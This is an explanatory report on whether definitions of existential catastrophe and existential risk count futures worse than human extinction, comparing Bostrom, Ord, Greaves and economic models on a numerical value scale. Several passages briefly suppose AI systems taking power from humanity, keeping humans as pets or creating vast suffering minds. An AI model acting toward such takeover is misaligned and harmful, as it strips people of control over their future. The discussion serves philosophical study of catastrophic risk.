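# Whether definitions of existential catastrophe include outcomes worse than human extinction

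## The terms and a common scale for comparing futures

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity's long-term future or permanently ruins it, and existential risk is the chance of such an event. The terms are common in discussions of the worst that nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do, often with an estimate attached, such as a 10% existential risk over the next century. It is less settled which events such an estimate covers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) reviewed the candidate definitions and found neither complete clarity nor uniform terminology about which events qualify.

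Suppose a regime takes over the whole world, technology makes it impossible to overthrow, and it keeps billions of people in misery for ever. If the person who gave the 10% figure meant extinction, the figure excludes this future, because humanity survives. If they meant any permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, the figure presumably includes it, but also includes a quick, painless extinction, which the regime's subjects might well have preferred.

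### The vocabulary

In this literature, "extinction" means premature extinction. Greaves notes that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, and this distant end doesn't affect any decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, add that extinction requires the human population to fall to zero without a morally valuable successor taking its place. Without the successor condition, the slow evolution of Homo sapiens into another flourishing species would count as a disaster.

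Existential catastrophe is usually a wider term than extinction, but writers define it differently. Some reserve it for extinction. Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013), which contains the best-known definition, also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. Toby Ord defines it as the destruction of that potential, and others define it as a large loss of expected value. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example of a catastrophe in the wider sense without extinction, in which a superintelligent AI takes power from humanity and builds a future of almost no value but keeps some humans alive, much as people conserve giant pandas.

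An existential catastrophe is an event, and existential risk is the probability of that event. Published work has confused the two. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis cites a model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie in which each pandemic of a certain kind has a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, this means that most such pandemics carry no risk of extinction, which is implausible. The modellers probably meant that one in ten thousand would cause extinction.

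A second confusion causes more misreading of estimates. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, observed that people often understand existential risk mainly as the risk of human extinction. Estimates of the two then end up side by side. For instance, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* lists a forecast of about 4% for extinction, from the prediction platform Metaculus, next to Ord's 16% for existential catastrophe of every kind. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in what is being estimated rather than from disagreement about the world.

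Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, uses the name unrecoverable dystopia for a world that still has its civilization but has become locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". Lock-in means that a state of the world has become practically impossible to reverse. Whether anybody knows this is a separate matter. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that AI has made permanent, though only its inner core is aware of it. The population goes on organising resistance and, given its evidence, hopes quite rationally for success. Intuitively, she thinks, the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and a later discovery of the lock-in would only reveal it. (She grants that one could resist the intuition.)

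A suffering risk, or s-risk, is the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. In the later wording of the Foundational Research Institute's *S-risks* (2017), it is the risk of an amount of suffering that is significant relative to expected future suffering. A suffering catastrophe happens when such a risk comes true. According to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, people often use "s-risks" more narrowly, for outcomes worse than human extinction. It is safer to keep the two ideas separate, because a future can contain astronomical suffering and still, on some ethical views, be better than no future at all.

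### Extinction as zero

A numerical scale makes it easier to follow claims that a future is worse than extinction. On the scale used here, humanity's immediate and painless extinction has the value 0, and the best future humanity could reach has the value 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale of this kind and define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

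The zero is a reference point, like the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale, so values can fall below it. Greaves similarly defines the value of humanity's future as what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. Because this value is a difference between two outcomes, she does not need to assume a natural neutral point at which the universe is neither good nor bad. Anything that would happen with or without humans, such as the pleasures of aliens that humans never meet, is the same in both outcomes and cancels out.

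The scale sets 0 at painless extinction because real extinctions would involve suffering, and a zero point defined as extinction of any kind would shift with the amount of suffering. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, separates the value of humanity's absence from the value of the process that leads to it, and compares an asteroid impact that brings a long countdown and mass agony with an odourless gas that kills everyone instantly. Both leave the same empty future, but the asteroid falls somewhat below 0 because of the suffering it causes. On views that give great weight to the very long future, this difference is small, though the suffering is an enormous harm to the people who die.

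The numbers between and below the two fixed points come from gambles. A future has the value 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. For a bad future the test runs the other way: mix it with the best future until the gamble is exactly as good as certain extinction. If the best future needs a probability p for the gamble to break even, and the bad future has the value −x, then

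p × 1 − (1 − p) × x = 0, so x = p / (1 − p).

If a coin toss between the best future and the bad one has an expected value of zero, the bad future has a value of −1. If the chance of the best future must be 99.99% for the expected value to be zero, the bad future's value is about −10,000.

This method works only for ethical views that can compare any two prospects, rank them consistently, and trade off probabilities smoothly, and Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that not every reasonable view does so. The sizes of scores cannot be compared across views, because the unit on each view is the value of the best future according to that view. A score of −10,000 on one view and −1 on another therefore does not show that the first gives torture ten thousand times more weight. For most purposes, the sign of a score matters more than the exact figure.

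Writers on the subject do not always use the lower half of the scale. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) places existential catastrophe at 0 and near-best futures at 1. He counts s-risks as part of the quality of the future if humanity survives, separately from the chance of survival, and says his series is generally about making good futures better, not avoiding net-negative ones. That focus is reasonable for his purpose, but a scale that starts at 0 cannot represent the regime that keeps billions in misery.

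### What puts a future below zero

A future falls below 0 when it is worse than human extinction. To be that bad, it must contain enough that is bad in itself to outweigh any good in it. A future can be grim, or much worse than the present, without meeting this condition. For example, a world of people who are poor and unfree but glad to be alive may be a huge waste and still be better than extinction.

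Futures worse than extinction are usually described as containing lives so bad that it would have been better had they never begun. The Foundational Research Institute gives chickens in battery cages as a familiar example, and says that being tortured for the rest of one's life, without hope of escape, is arguably worse than dying in a car crash. Most people can accept both judgements, but they disagree about how much suffering of this kind would make a future worse than extinction.

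The Institute's thought experiment makes the disagreement fairly exact. It describes a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. If the two are equally intense, and an ethical view gives each unit of suffering w times the weight of a unit of happiness, the balance is 0.75 − 0.25w, measured in universes full of happiness. Classical utilitarianism sets w at 1, which gives 0.5, so this future is half as good as a wholly happy universe. At w = 3 the balance is zero, and above 3 extinction would have been better. People who agree on every fact about this universe can therefore disagree about whether it is better than extinction.

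Suffering-focused views make w large, and some go further. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes views that give intense suffering lexical priority, which means that no amount of happiness can make up for a net increase in it. These views have no finite w, and the gambles fail too, because even a minute chance of such suffering makes a gamble worse than painless extinction. The guide also describes the Asymmetry, the view that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral. If so, the happy three quarters of the universe add nothing to the total, at least where they consist of new lives, and the suffering quarter brings it below 0.

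Other views reach the same conclusion because of how they add up goods and bads. DiGiovanni reports that many people feel each additional miserable life is equally bad, however many there already are, but that additional happy lives matter less as their number grows. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that if the value of good things approaches a ceiling and the badness of bad things does not, a tiny proportion of bad can outweigh everything good in a civilization spread across the stars. Their illustrative score for the worst feasible future is −1 if value has no limit in either direction, and also −1 on a view that limits it in both, but −10,000 if only the good has a limit.

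A future's place on the scale also depends on whose lives count and how good a life must be to add value. Greaves mentions writers who think humanity's early extinction would be a net good because of what humans do to other animals. On that view, even a fairly ordinary future would fall below 0. Moorhouse and MacAskill believe that the suffering in animal farming may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries, but they don't say that a continuation of today's world would be worse than extinction. They also discuss critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold. On such a view, a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might have negative value even if none of them suffered.

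The scale fails for views at the far end of this range. If extinction is the best outcome humanity can reach, as the strictest suffering-focused views may imply, then 0 and 1 are the same point and the numbers between them are meaningless. Greaves raises a similar problem for definitions that use extinction as their benchmark, which pick out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. People with such views can still ask whether a future is better or worse than extinction, but they cannot use the distance from 0 to 1 to measure by how much.

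### Four test futures

Definitions are easier to examine against fixed cases, and four will do.

- Extinction: everyone dies at once and without pain, and nothing of moral value takes humanity's place.
- The bearable dystopia: an oppressive order lasts for ever and closes off nearly everything humanity might have achieved, but the people in it have lives worth living.
- The miserable dystopia: an equally permanent order, in which most lives are worse than non-existence.
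- The mixed future: most of civilization flourishes, on a vast scale, and a part of it suffers on a vast scale too.

The scale sets extinction at 0. A bearable dystopia could be ruled by an AI instead of a human tyrant. *Risks of astronomical suffering* gives the example of a misaligned artificial general intelligence (a broadly capable AI whose goals differ from those of its makers) that keeps humans as "pets", limiting their growth but not causing immense suffering.

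The two dystopias may look alike from the outside. Forethought points out that a permanent world dictator could produce anything from the worst possible society to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. A future's place on the scale therefore depends mostly on the lives of the people under the regime, and words such as "totalitarian" or "locked in" do not settle it.

The Foundational Research Institute describes one version of the mixed future, in which a quarter of the universe is suffering. This would not require anyone to be cruel, because, as the Institute suggests, the first sentient AI systems might be unable to communicate in language, in which case people could make very large numbers of them suffer without noticing.

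A definition of existential catastrophe can fail to handle these futures in two ways. It can leave a future out, so that a 10% estimate under that definition contains no information about it, and the chance of a miserable dystopia might be zero or a further 10%. Or it can include the future without distinguishing it from extinction. The second failure is easier to miss. Suppose two forecasters both put existential risk at 10% under a definition that includes dystopias, and both expect a future worth 0.1 if no catastrophe happens. The first has only extinction in mind, so the expected value of the future is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The second has only the miserable dystopia in mind and values it at −1, so the expected value is 0.09 − 0.10 = −0.01. Both report the same existential risk, but the second forecaster's figures imply that immediate painless extinction would be slightly better than letting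 history continue.

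## Definitions that count only extinction

The narrowest definitions of existential catastrophe count only human extinction, so they exclude every future in which humanity survives, however bad it is. Defining extinction exactly takes some care. Greaves starts with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and corrects it step by step.

### From the human species to intelligent, sentient life

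Greaves first adds the word "premature", since humanity will die out eventually whatever happens. She then gives two reasons why the end of humanity would be so much worse than the end of another species. Humans have a greater capacity for wellbeing than most other animals. They are also intelligent enough to have developed technology that supports far more people at far higher living standards, and only they have a realistic prospect of settling other parts of the universe. Another kind of being with both properties could replace Homo sapiens without a catastrophe, at least from an impartial point of view. Greaves mentions genetically enhanced "posthumanity", artificial intelligence and a mutated competitor species. The definition could therefore refer to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" instead of "the human species".

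The words "on Earth" are also a problem. If Earth became uninhabitable and people built equally good settlements on other planets, no intelligent life would remain on Earth, yet nothing catastrophic would have happened. But deleting the words makes the definition too narrow. If everyone descended from life on Earth died, intelligent, sentient life would still not be extinct as long as an unrelated alien civilization survived in another galaxy. Greaves instead uses "Earth-originating", and her best extinction-based definition is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

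A being can be intelligent and sentient and still lead a terrible life. Greaves says in a footnote that what fundamentally matters is the existence of large numbers of beings with high welfare throughout the long future. She thinks it need not be an existential catastrophe if, for example, an AI that feels nothing itself outlives humanity and goes on to create many such beings. Her definition contains no condition about welfare, so it matches what she says matters only if the successors' lives go well.

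### The regime and the supervolcano

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) begin with what they call the simple definition, that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the end of existence of our descendants. They test it on Example A, in which a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, with no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that agriculture fails for decades and nobody survives.

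Under the simple definition, the existential catastrophe is the eruption. The takeover doesn't qualify, because people go on living and having children under the regime for thousands of years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think this identifies the wrong event. In their view, the eruption was bad, but most of the damage came with the lock-in, after which something was bound to cause extinction eventually.

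The takeover might still count under the definition if it indirectly caused the extinction, perhaps because a free humanity would have stored more food or settled other planets. But whether it counted would then depend on how the regime ended. If the regime lasted as long as physics allowed, the takeover would have caused no premature extinction, and the definition would not count it.

The date matters for estimates of existential risk over a fixed period. Suppose the takeover happens in 2080 and the eruption three thousand years later. A forecaster who foresees both events and uses the simple definition should still report no existential catastrophe before 2100.

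If life under the regime is bad enough, the definition also gets the direction of the change wrong. Suppose the future under the regime is worth −1 on the scale used here. Leaving aside the suffering of the famine itself, the eruption raises the value of the remaining future from below 0 to roughly 0. The simple definition would then call the eruption a catastrophe, even though it ended the misery, and would not apply the word to the event that began it.

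Greaves lists further cases, none involving a tyrant, that even her repaired definition leaves out. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence, with advanced civilization never returning. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer, so a definition based on when humanity ends would not count the loss.

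### The case for stopping at extinction

The case for counting only extinction is reasonable, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord make part of it themselves. They like the simple definition because it marks a natural division and is easy to understand. They also say that the rival definitions often agree on whether something is an existential risk, and that plain language helps more people follow the discussion.

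Title 6 of the US Code (GovInfo) defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". The definition comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. Pielke (2024) explains in *Global Existential Risks* that the Act requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate an expert assessment of such risks. The Act has a separate term, global catastrophic risk, for events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization. That term would presumably cover a permanent dystopia, as well as disasters from which the world could recover.

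An extinction-only definition also doesn't require a theory of value. People can agree that everyone has died without agreeing on what makes a life good or how to weigh suffering against happiness. Greaves observes that only the extinction-based definitions among those she surveys are purely descriptive. She reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have suggested to her that this could be an advantage. Some scientific settings discourage openly evaluative language, and a descriptive definition might make existential risk easier to discuss there.

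Greaves isn't persuaded. She thinks scientists can study particular events, such as an AI takeover that locks in a regime, without evaluative language, and leave it to others to say why those events matter. She also doubts that a descriptive definition helps people who disagree about values. They would agree on which events count as existential catastrophes but not on how bad those events are, and an evaluative definition would do the reverse. She finds neither clearly better for discussion. For people who think extinction would not be very bad, the descriptive term would be precise but would not refer to a great catastrophe.

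Extinction is also easier to check than most alternatives. People can always tell whether humanity still exists, but they might live under a permanent dictatorship for generations without knowing that it was permanent. Forecasting questions can make the criterion more exact by specifying a number of survivors.

One advantage of counting only extinction is that its likelihood can sometimes be estimated from evidence. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledges that existential risk in Bostrom's sense includes irrecoverable collapse and "more esoteric dystopian scenarios", but he restricts his review to what could kill everyone and how likely it is. He cites an estimate, based on how long the genus Homo has survived, that the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity is below 1 in 870,000 in any given year, or below about 1 in 8,700 per century. There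 is no similar track record from which to estimate the rate of permanent dictatorships.

The advantage is smaller for the risks thought to be larger. A long history without engineered pathogens is little evidence of how likely one is to kill everybody, and ÓhÉigeartaigh writes that robust likelihoods are not possible for such risks. Counting only extinction also leaves out a great deal of harm. He cites a model in which a nuclear war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, and judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. An extinction-only estimate would exclude such a war even if the survivors never rebuilt civilization.

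Some people object to the wider usage because they think the word "existential" should concern existence, and a dictatorship need not threaten anyone's existence. Greaves has some sympathy with this objection, but replies that it is an argument for renaming the wider concept, which would still need a definition. She adds that the concept arguably does concern the existence of something, a flourishing future for humanity, and she keeps the word for continuity with earlier work.

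Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest saying "extinction risk" whenever that term will do. This keeps nearly all the benefits of an extinction-only definition of "existential risk", because "extinction risk" is just as clear to the public, as descriptive and as easy to check. Readers can also see that it excludes dystopias. There are good arguments for studying extinction separately, but they give little reason to use a term that other writers define more broadly.

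### Zero utility in economic models

Economists who weigh faster growth against the dangers of AI have to put a number on catastrophe, and they usually choose zero. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth. In one version of his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, but there is a one-time probability δ that every human dies. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and adds a constant to the utility of the living so that they prefer life to death. The decision rule is to adopt the AI if

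welfare without AI < (1 − δ) × welfare with AI.

The catastrophe doesn't appear in the rule because δ × 0 = 0.

Setting death at zero is harmless in itself, and this report's scale does the same with extinction. The problem is leaving out everything below zero. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, one of the values Jones uses, an average American's utility is 6 today and could rise to at most 7 with unlimited wealth. At that setting, his formula would give negative utility to anyone with less than a seventh of today's average consumption. Nobody in the model becomes that poor, because consumption only grows and the only thing that can go wrong is death.

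At this setting, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%, if AI doesn't also reduce ordinary mortality. It is easy to work out what happens if the catastrophe can be worse than death. Take welfare with successful AI as 1. A cutoff of 4.9% means that welfare without AI is 0.951. If the catastrophe is worth −x instead of 0, the cutoff satisfies

0.951 = (1 − δ) − δx, so δ = 0.049 / (1 + x).

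With x = 1, the largest acceptable risk falls to about 2.5%, and with x = 10 to about 0.45%. The cutoff depends only on the average value of the possible catastrophes. If nine in ten were painless extinctions, worth 0, and the tenth was worth −10, the average would be −1 and the cutoff would again be about 2.5%. A cutoff calculated with a floor at zero is therefore too high if some possible catastrophes are worse than extinction and none are better.

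The floor also means that extra years of life can never make an outcome worse in the model. When Jones assumes that AI halves the mortality rate, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. This makes sense if people's lives are good. Longer lives would make matters worse under the regime that keeps billions in misery, but the model cannot represent this harm.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses the same structure, in which people receive future utility only if they survive. He models the risk from AI the way economists modelled deaths from Covid-19. In his baseline, it is optimal to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if nobody cares about future generations. The calculation values each life at about $10 million, a figure that American policymakers use for preventing deaths. It assigns no value to avoiding outcomes worse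 than death, so including them would be a reason to spend more.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) defines catastrophe to include more than extinction, but its welfare calculation treats doom as death. The paper quotes Ord's definition of existential risk, and its formula for "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, covers "human extinction or permanent disempowerment". However, the model explicitly requires that consumption never fall below subsistence, where utility is zero. Growiec and Prettner call non-negative utility essential because they assume that utility drops to zero at death, so nobody alive in the model can be worse off than the dead. They mention physical and mental suffering in a dystopia under AI rule, but they model it as one of the side effects that add to the danger of extinction, not as negative utility. They also report Ord's one in six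 as a probability of human extinction, although his figure covers existential catastrophe of every kind.

### The test futures

Extinction-only definitions count one of the four test futures, extinction, and exclude both dystopias and the mixed future. Under these definitions, someone certain that the miserable dystopia would come and last as long as physics allowed could truthfully report an existential risk of zero.

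The definition excludes the mixed future even for someone whose view of suffering makes it worse than extinction. This drawback arises because the definition needs no theory of value, and so gives the same answer whichever theory is correct.

In a fifth case, which is harder to classify, an AI kills every human and then creates an enormous number of other minds, most of which suffer intensely. This is an existential catastrophe under the plainest definition, the extinction of the human species. But that definition doesn't distinguish it from an asteroid impact that leaves the planet empty, even though the empty planet has a value of 0 and the future with suffering minds may be far below 0.

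The more careful definitions can fail to count the case at all. If the suffering minds are intelligent as well as sentient, Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life has not gone extinct, so on a literal reading of Greaves's repaired version no existential catastrophe has occurred. She plainly doesn't intend this, given her footnote about high welfare. If the minds can suffer but are not intelligent, as might be true of simulated animals, her definition counts the case, again as ordinary extinction. Under the simple definition, the answer depends on whether minds made by our machines are "our descendants", which Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave open.

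Even when a definition that counts only extinction includes an outcome worse than extinction, the resulting probability doesn't reflect what happens after everyone dies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone and fill the solar system with suffering, and researchers find a way to ensure that such an AI would leave the solar system empty instead. The value of that outcome would rise from far below 0 to 0, but the estimate of existential risk would remain 10%.

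## Definitions that count lost potential

A lost-potential definition counts extinction and any other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity could achieve. It therefore includes the permanent dictatorships that extinction-only definitions leave out. The best-known versions are Bostrom's, published in 2002 and revised in 2013, and Ord's. Under all of these definitions, a permanent hell qualifies because of the good that humanity can no longer achieve, regardless of how much suffering it contains.

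### Bostrom's four classes

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect (personal, local or global) and how badly ("endurable" or "terminal"). Existential risks are global and terminal. A terminal outcome either annihilates its victims or permanently cripples them, so that they lose most of their potential to live as they would like. Bostrom's examples are death, severe permanent brain injury and a life sentence in prison for one person, and genocide and permanent enslavement for a whole people.

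Bostrom's scale of intensity has only two levels, endurable and terminal, which differ in whether recovery is possible. A world war or a ten-year Nazi-style Reich would be endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A quick death and a lifetime of torture are both terminal, and the scale has no higher level for the torture.

The definition has the same structure. An existential risk is one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom divides such outcomes into four classes:

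- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth goes extinct in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity never develops into "posthumanity", a civilization that technology has carried far beyond the present human condition.
- Shrieks: humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irrevocably loses all, or nearly all, of what we value.

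Bostrom's classification has no separate class for futures worse than extinction. He mentions such a future in a parenthesis under shrieks, in a scenario about an upload, which is a human mind running on a computer. The upload repeatedly improves its own intelligence until it is far more powerful than everybody else, and it stops other people from uploading. The posthuman world might then reflect the preferences of a single egoist. Bostrom says this could in the worst case be "worse than worthless", but he classifies the scenario as a shriek because it realizes only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable. An upload that spent the solar system's resources on private amusements would be a shriek for the same reason as one that spent them on torture.

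Totalitarian regimes appear in two of the classes. A world government that used surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently would be a crunch, and Bostrom gives *Brave New World* as a well-known example. A government that had posthuman technology but allowed only a small part of the good that technology could do would be a shriek. The miserable dystopia could be either, depending on its technology, so a regime's class is little guide to how its subjects live.

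Whimpers are similar. Bostrom's main example is competition among uploads and machine intelligences that can copy themselves almost instantly. Those that spend resources on unproductive "hobbies" lose out to those that don't, and the activities that survive may not involve consciousness. A universe of unconscious machines would be worth roughly 0 on the scale used here. Competition might also favour workers who suffer, which would be much worse than 0, but Bostrom says only that a whimper ends with a minuscule amount of what we value, or none.

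In his discussion of bangs, Bostrom does consider whether the future would be good or bad. Humanity could end if everybody decided to stop having children, as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement hopes. Bostrom thinks this should not count as an existential disaster if it really were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, but a collective suicide based on a mistake about this would count. He says that the definition of bangs rests on the implicit assumption that being alive is not worse than not existing.

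This assumption matters in the case of the supervolcano that ends a totalitarian regime. If most of the regime's subjects have lives worse than non-existence, the assumption fails and the eruption is not a bang. An extinction-only definition would count the eruption as an existential catastrophe no matter how miserable the subjects were.

A definition that includes more than extinction needs a theory of value. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though he thinks some would qualify on most reasonable views. He leaves open whether a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive today. If it must, he notes, even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost all of them would have died first unless life extension or cryonics had saved them.

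### The revision of 2013

Bostrom's 2013 paper defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth "or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" is useful because a dictator who could build prison camps across the galaxy would have great potential in the ordinary sense, but no potential for desirable development.

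The paper also classifies risks on a finer grid of scope and severity. Scope now runs from personal to pan-generational, meaning affecting all or almost all future generations. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, meaning death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. Existential risks are those with at least pan-generational scope and at least crushing severity. "At least" leaves room for worse outcomes, and Bostrom allows for extending the severity axis to "hellish". Max Daniel of the Foundational Research Institute later used the grid to locate suffering risks.

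With this extension, the grid distinguishes outcomes that the definition does not. Its severity scale measures how badly an outcome affects people, so a hellish outcome ranks as worse than a crushing one. The definition is based on people's potential, and they could achieve nothing desirable after either a painless extinction or a permanent descent into hell. Estimates of existential risk normally give one probability for everything that meets the definition, so they don't separate crushing outcomes from hellish ones, even if the forecaster had the whole grid in mind.

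Four new classes replace the bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. They are defined in terms of technological maturity, which Bostrom describes as a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
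- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

The miserable dystopia could be in any of the last three classes. It is permanent stagnation if it prevents technological maturity, flawed realization if it arrives with mature technology, and subsequent ruination if it overthrows a mature and promising civilization. Bostrom calls a flaw "dismal" if the civilization can realize only a small part of the value otherwise available, so futures worth 0.05 and −10,000 both meet this condition.

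Unlike the 2002 paper, Bostrom's revised definition counts premature extinction even though it would be fairly benign under some theories of value. The definition requires a value judgment only when civilization survives, since survival counts as a catastrophe only if civilization has lost its potential for something desirable. An estimate that follows this definition may include some events that someone with a strongly suffering-focused view would welcome.

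Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the 2013 definition handles their supervolcano case well, because it places the catastrophe at the point when the regime takes over and humanity loses its potential. Read literally, though, the definition also seems to count the eruption, which causes premature extinction. If the regime's subjects were miserable, the eruption would then count as an existential catastrophe even though it ended their misery.

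### Ord's definition and his dystopias

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves explains that Ord doesn't mention extinction separately because extinction would also destroy that potential. Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity* quotes Ord's explanation that "humanity" includes any new moral agents we create, and that the value of our actions depends partly on how they affect non-humans. The suffering of animals or digital minds is therefore relevant to how much value a future has.

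Ord includes near-complete destruction of humanity's potential, such as a permanent collapse that leaves room for very minor flourishing. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague, but requires that very little of the potential remain. Convergence Analysis would prefer the definition to say "the vast majority" of humanity's potential, since "destruction" could suggest that all of it must be lost. It puts smaller permanent losses in a separate category, "non-existential trajectory changes", and adds that "non-existential" doesn't mean unimportant.

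These definitions compare an outcome with what humanity could have achieved, not with the world as it is. Ord says that if our potential is far greater than the present state of civilization, locking in that state would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this with parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer straight away, but may have lost most of a good life. Under Bostrom's 2002 paper, a world that never developed posthuman technology would also count as a crunch. More generally, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that when the standard is the most optimistic future we could reach, failing to bring about an enormous improvement is itself a catastrophe.

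An estimate under such a definition can therefore cover very different futures. They range from a world like today's continuing forever, which many people would much prefer to extinction, to a regime that keeps billions in misery.

Ord lists three end states: extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilization) and unrecoverable dystopia. His definition includes the miserable dystopia because it destroys humanity's potential. Of the three end states, it fits only unrecoverable dystopia, since people are still alive and civilization is still standing. But Ord describes unrecoverable dystopia as having "little or no value", which puts it at 0 or slightly above. The miserable dystopia is the worst member of that category and is well below 0, so the description makes it sound much better than it is.

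A collapse of civilization could also have a value below 0, depending on how the survivors live. Small groups might live fairly good lives for a very long time, or they might go through endless famine and violence.

Ord then divides dystopias into three types by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to the article on dystopias on the EA Forum, a discussion site connected with effective altruism, nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the most famous enforced dystopia, and the article suggests North Korea as a possible real example. An undesired dystopia could presumably result from a race in which everyone gives up things they value to avoid falling behind, as in Bostrom's whimpers.

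Desired dystopias fall at very different points on the scale, so the number of people who want one is a poor guide to how bad it is. Convergence Analysis quotes three of Ord's examples. A world that has locked in a single fundamentalist religion could be bearable, or even pleasant for most believers. If we replaced ourselves with machines that cannot feel, the future would be worth about 0, at least on views that value only conscious experience. The third example is a world that never recognises some key form of harm and so continues it. If that harm were the suffering of an enormous number of digital minds, this world could be worse than extinction, even though nearly everyone with a say in the matter would be content.

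Some writers use a separate name for the worst cases. A second EA Forum article defines a "hellish existential catastrophe" (or "hyperexistential catastrophe") as one that destroys humanity's potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale. The second condition is needed because some events, such as painless extinction, would destroy potential without creating negative value.

### Whether potential can fall below zero

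Convergence Analysis doubts that Bostrom explicitly says what he means by "potential", and it quotes Ord as saying that he deliberately did not define exactly how the possible futures determine potential. Bostrom's and Ord's definitions can therefore be read in more than one way.

On one reading, potential is the amount of good that humanity can still bring about, so it can't fall below zero. Extinction and the miserable dystopia both destroy all of it. Ord's wording fits this reading well. He gives extinction as an example of complete destruction, so no other outcome could destroy more potential.

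On another reading, potential is the value of the best future that humanity can still reach. If the people in a dystopia could still bring about a painless extinction, their potential is at least 0. It becomes negative only if the regime prevents even that, perhaps by keeping its subjects alive against their will.

Suppose humanity could have reached the best future, worth 1, but instead falls into a miserable dystopia worth −1 that it cannot escape, even through extinction. If potential cannot fall below 0, the loss is 1, the same as for extinction. If potential can be negative, the loss is 1 − (−1) = 2, twice as large. Both losses are big enough to count as an existential catastrophe, so the readings differ only in the size of the catastrophe. An estimate of only the probability of a catastrophe would be the same on either reading.

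The choice can also affect which events count when one catastrophe follows another. Suppose a bearable dystopia worth 0.05 becomes permanent, and centuries later a crueller ruler turns it into the miserable dystopia with no exit. The first change reduces potential from 1 to 0.05 and counts on both readings. If potential stops at 0, the second change can destroy only the remaining 0.05, which is too little to count when measured against the original potential. If potential can go negative, the second change is a loss of 1.05, slightly more than the loss of 1 from the extinction of a free humanity with its full potential.

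One could avoid this by measuring each loss against the potential left just before it. The crueller ruler would then destroy all the remaining potential, so the change would count as an existential catastrophe on both readings. But if potential cannot fall below 0, the bearable dystopia would lose exactly as much by going painlessly extinct as by descending into misery.

Short episodes of suffering show even more clearly that the definitions measure lost good. Greaves imagines a sadist who, in this century, creates and tortures more people than are expected to live after 2200. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss, and Greaves says that Ord intends the same. Humanity's prospects after 2200 are as good as before, so the episode is not an existential catastrophe under either definition, however many people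 the sadist tortures. Greaves thinks it might be sensible to exclude such cases, because they are unrealistic and would distract from the permanent losses that concern people in practice.

### Dictatorships with a way out

The word "permanently" makes Bostrom's definition hard to apply even to ordinary dystopias. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. They argue that the definition doesn't clearly settle whether this is an existential catastrophe, and that either answer is strange. If it isn't one, the definition leaves out the kind of event that we have the same reasons to avoid as existential catastrophes. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent. In their view, the difficulty arises because an event like this takeover can reduce humanity's potential without eliminating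 it.

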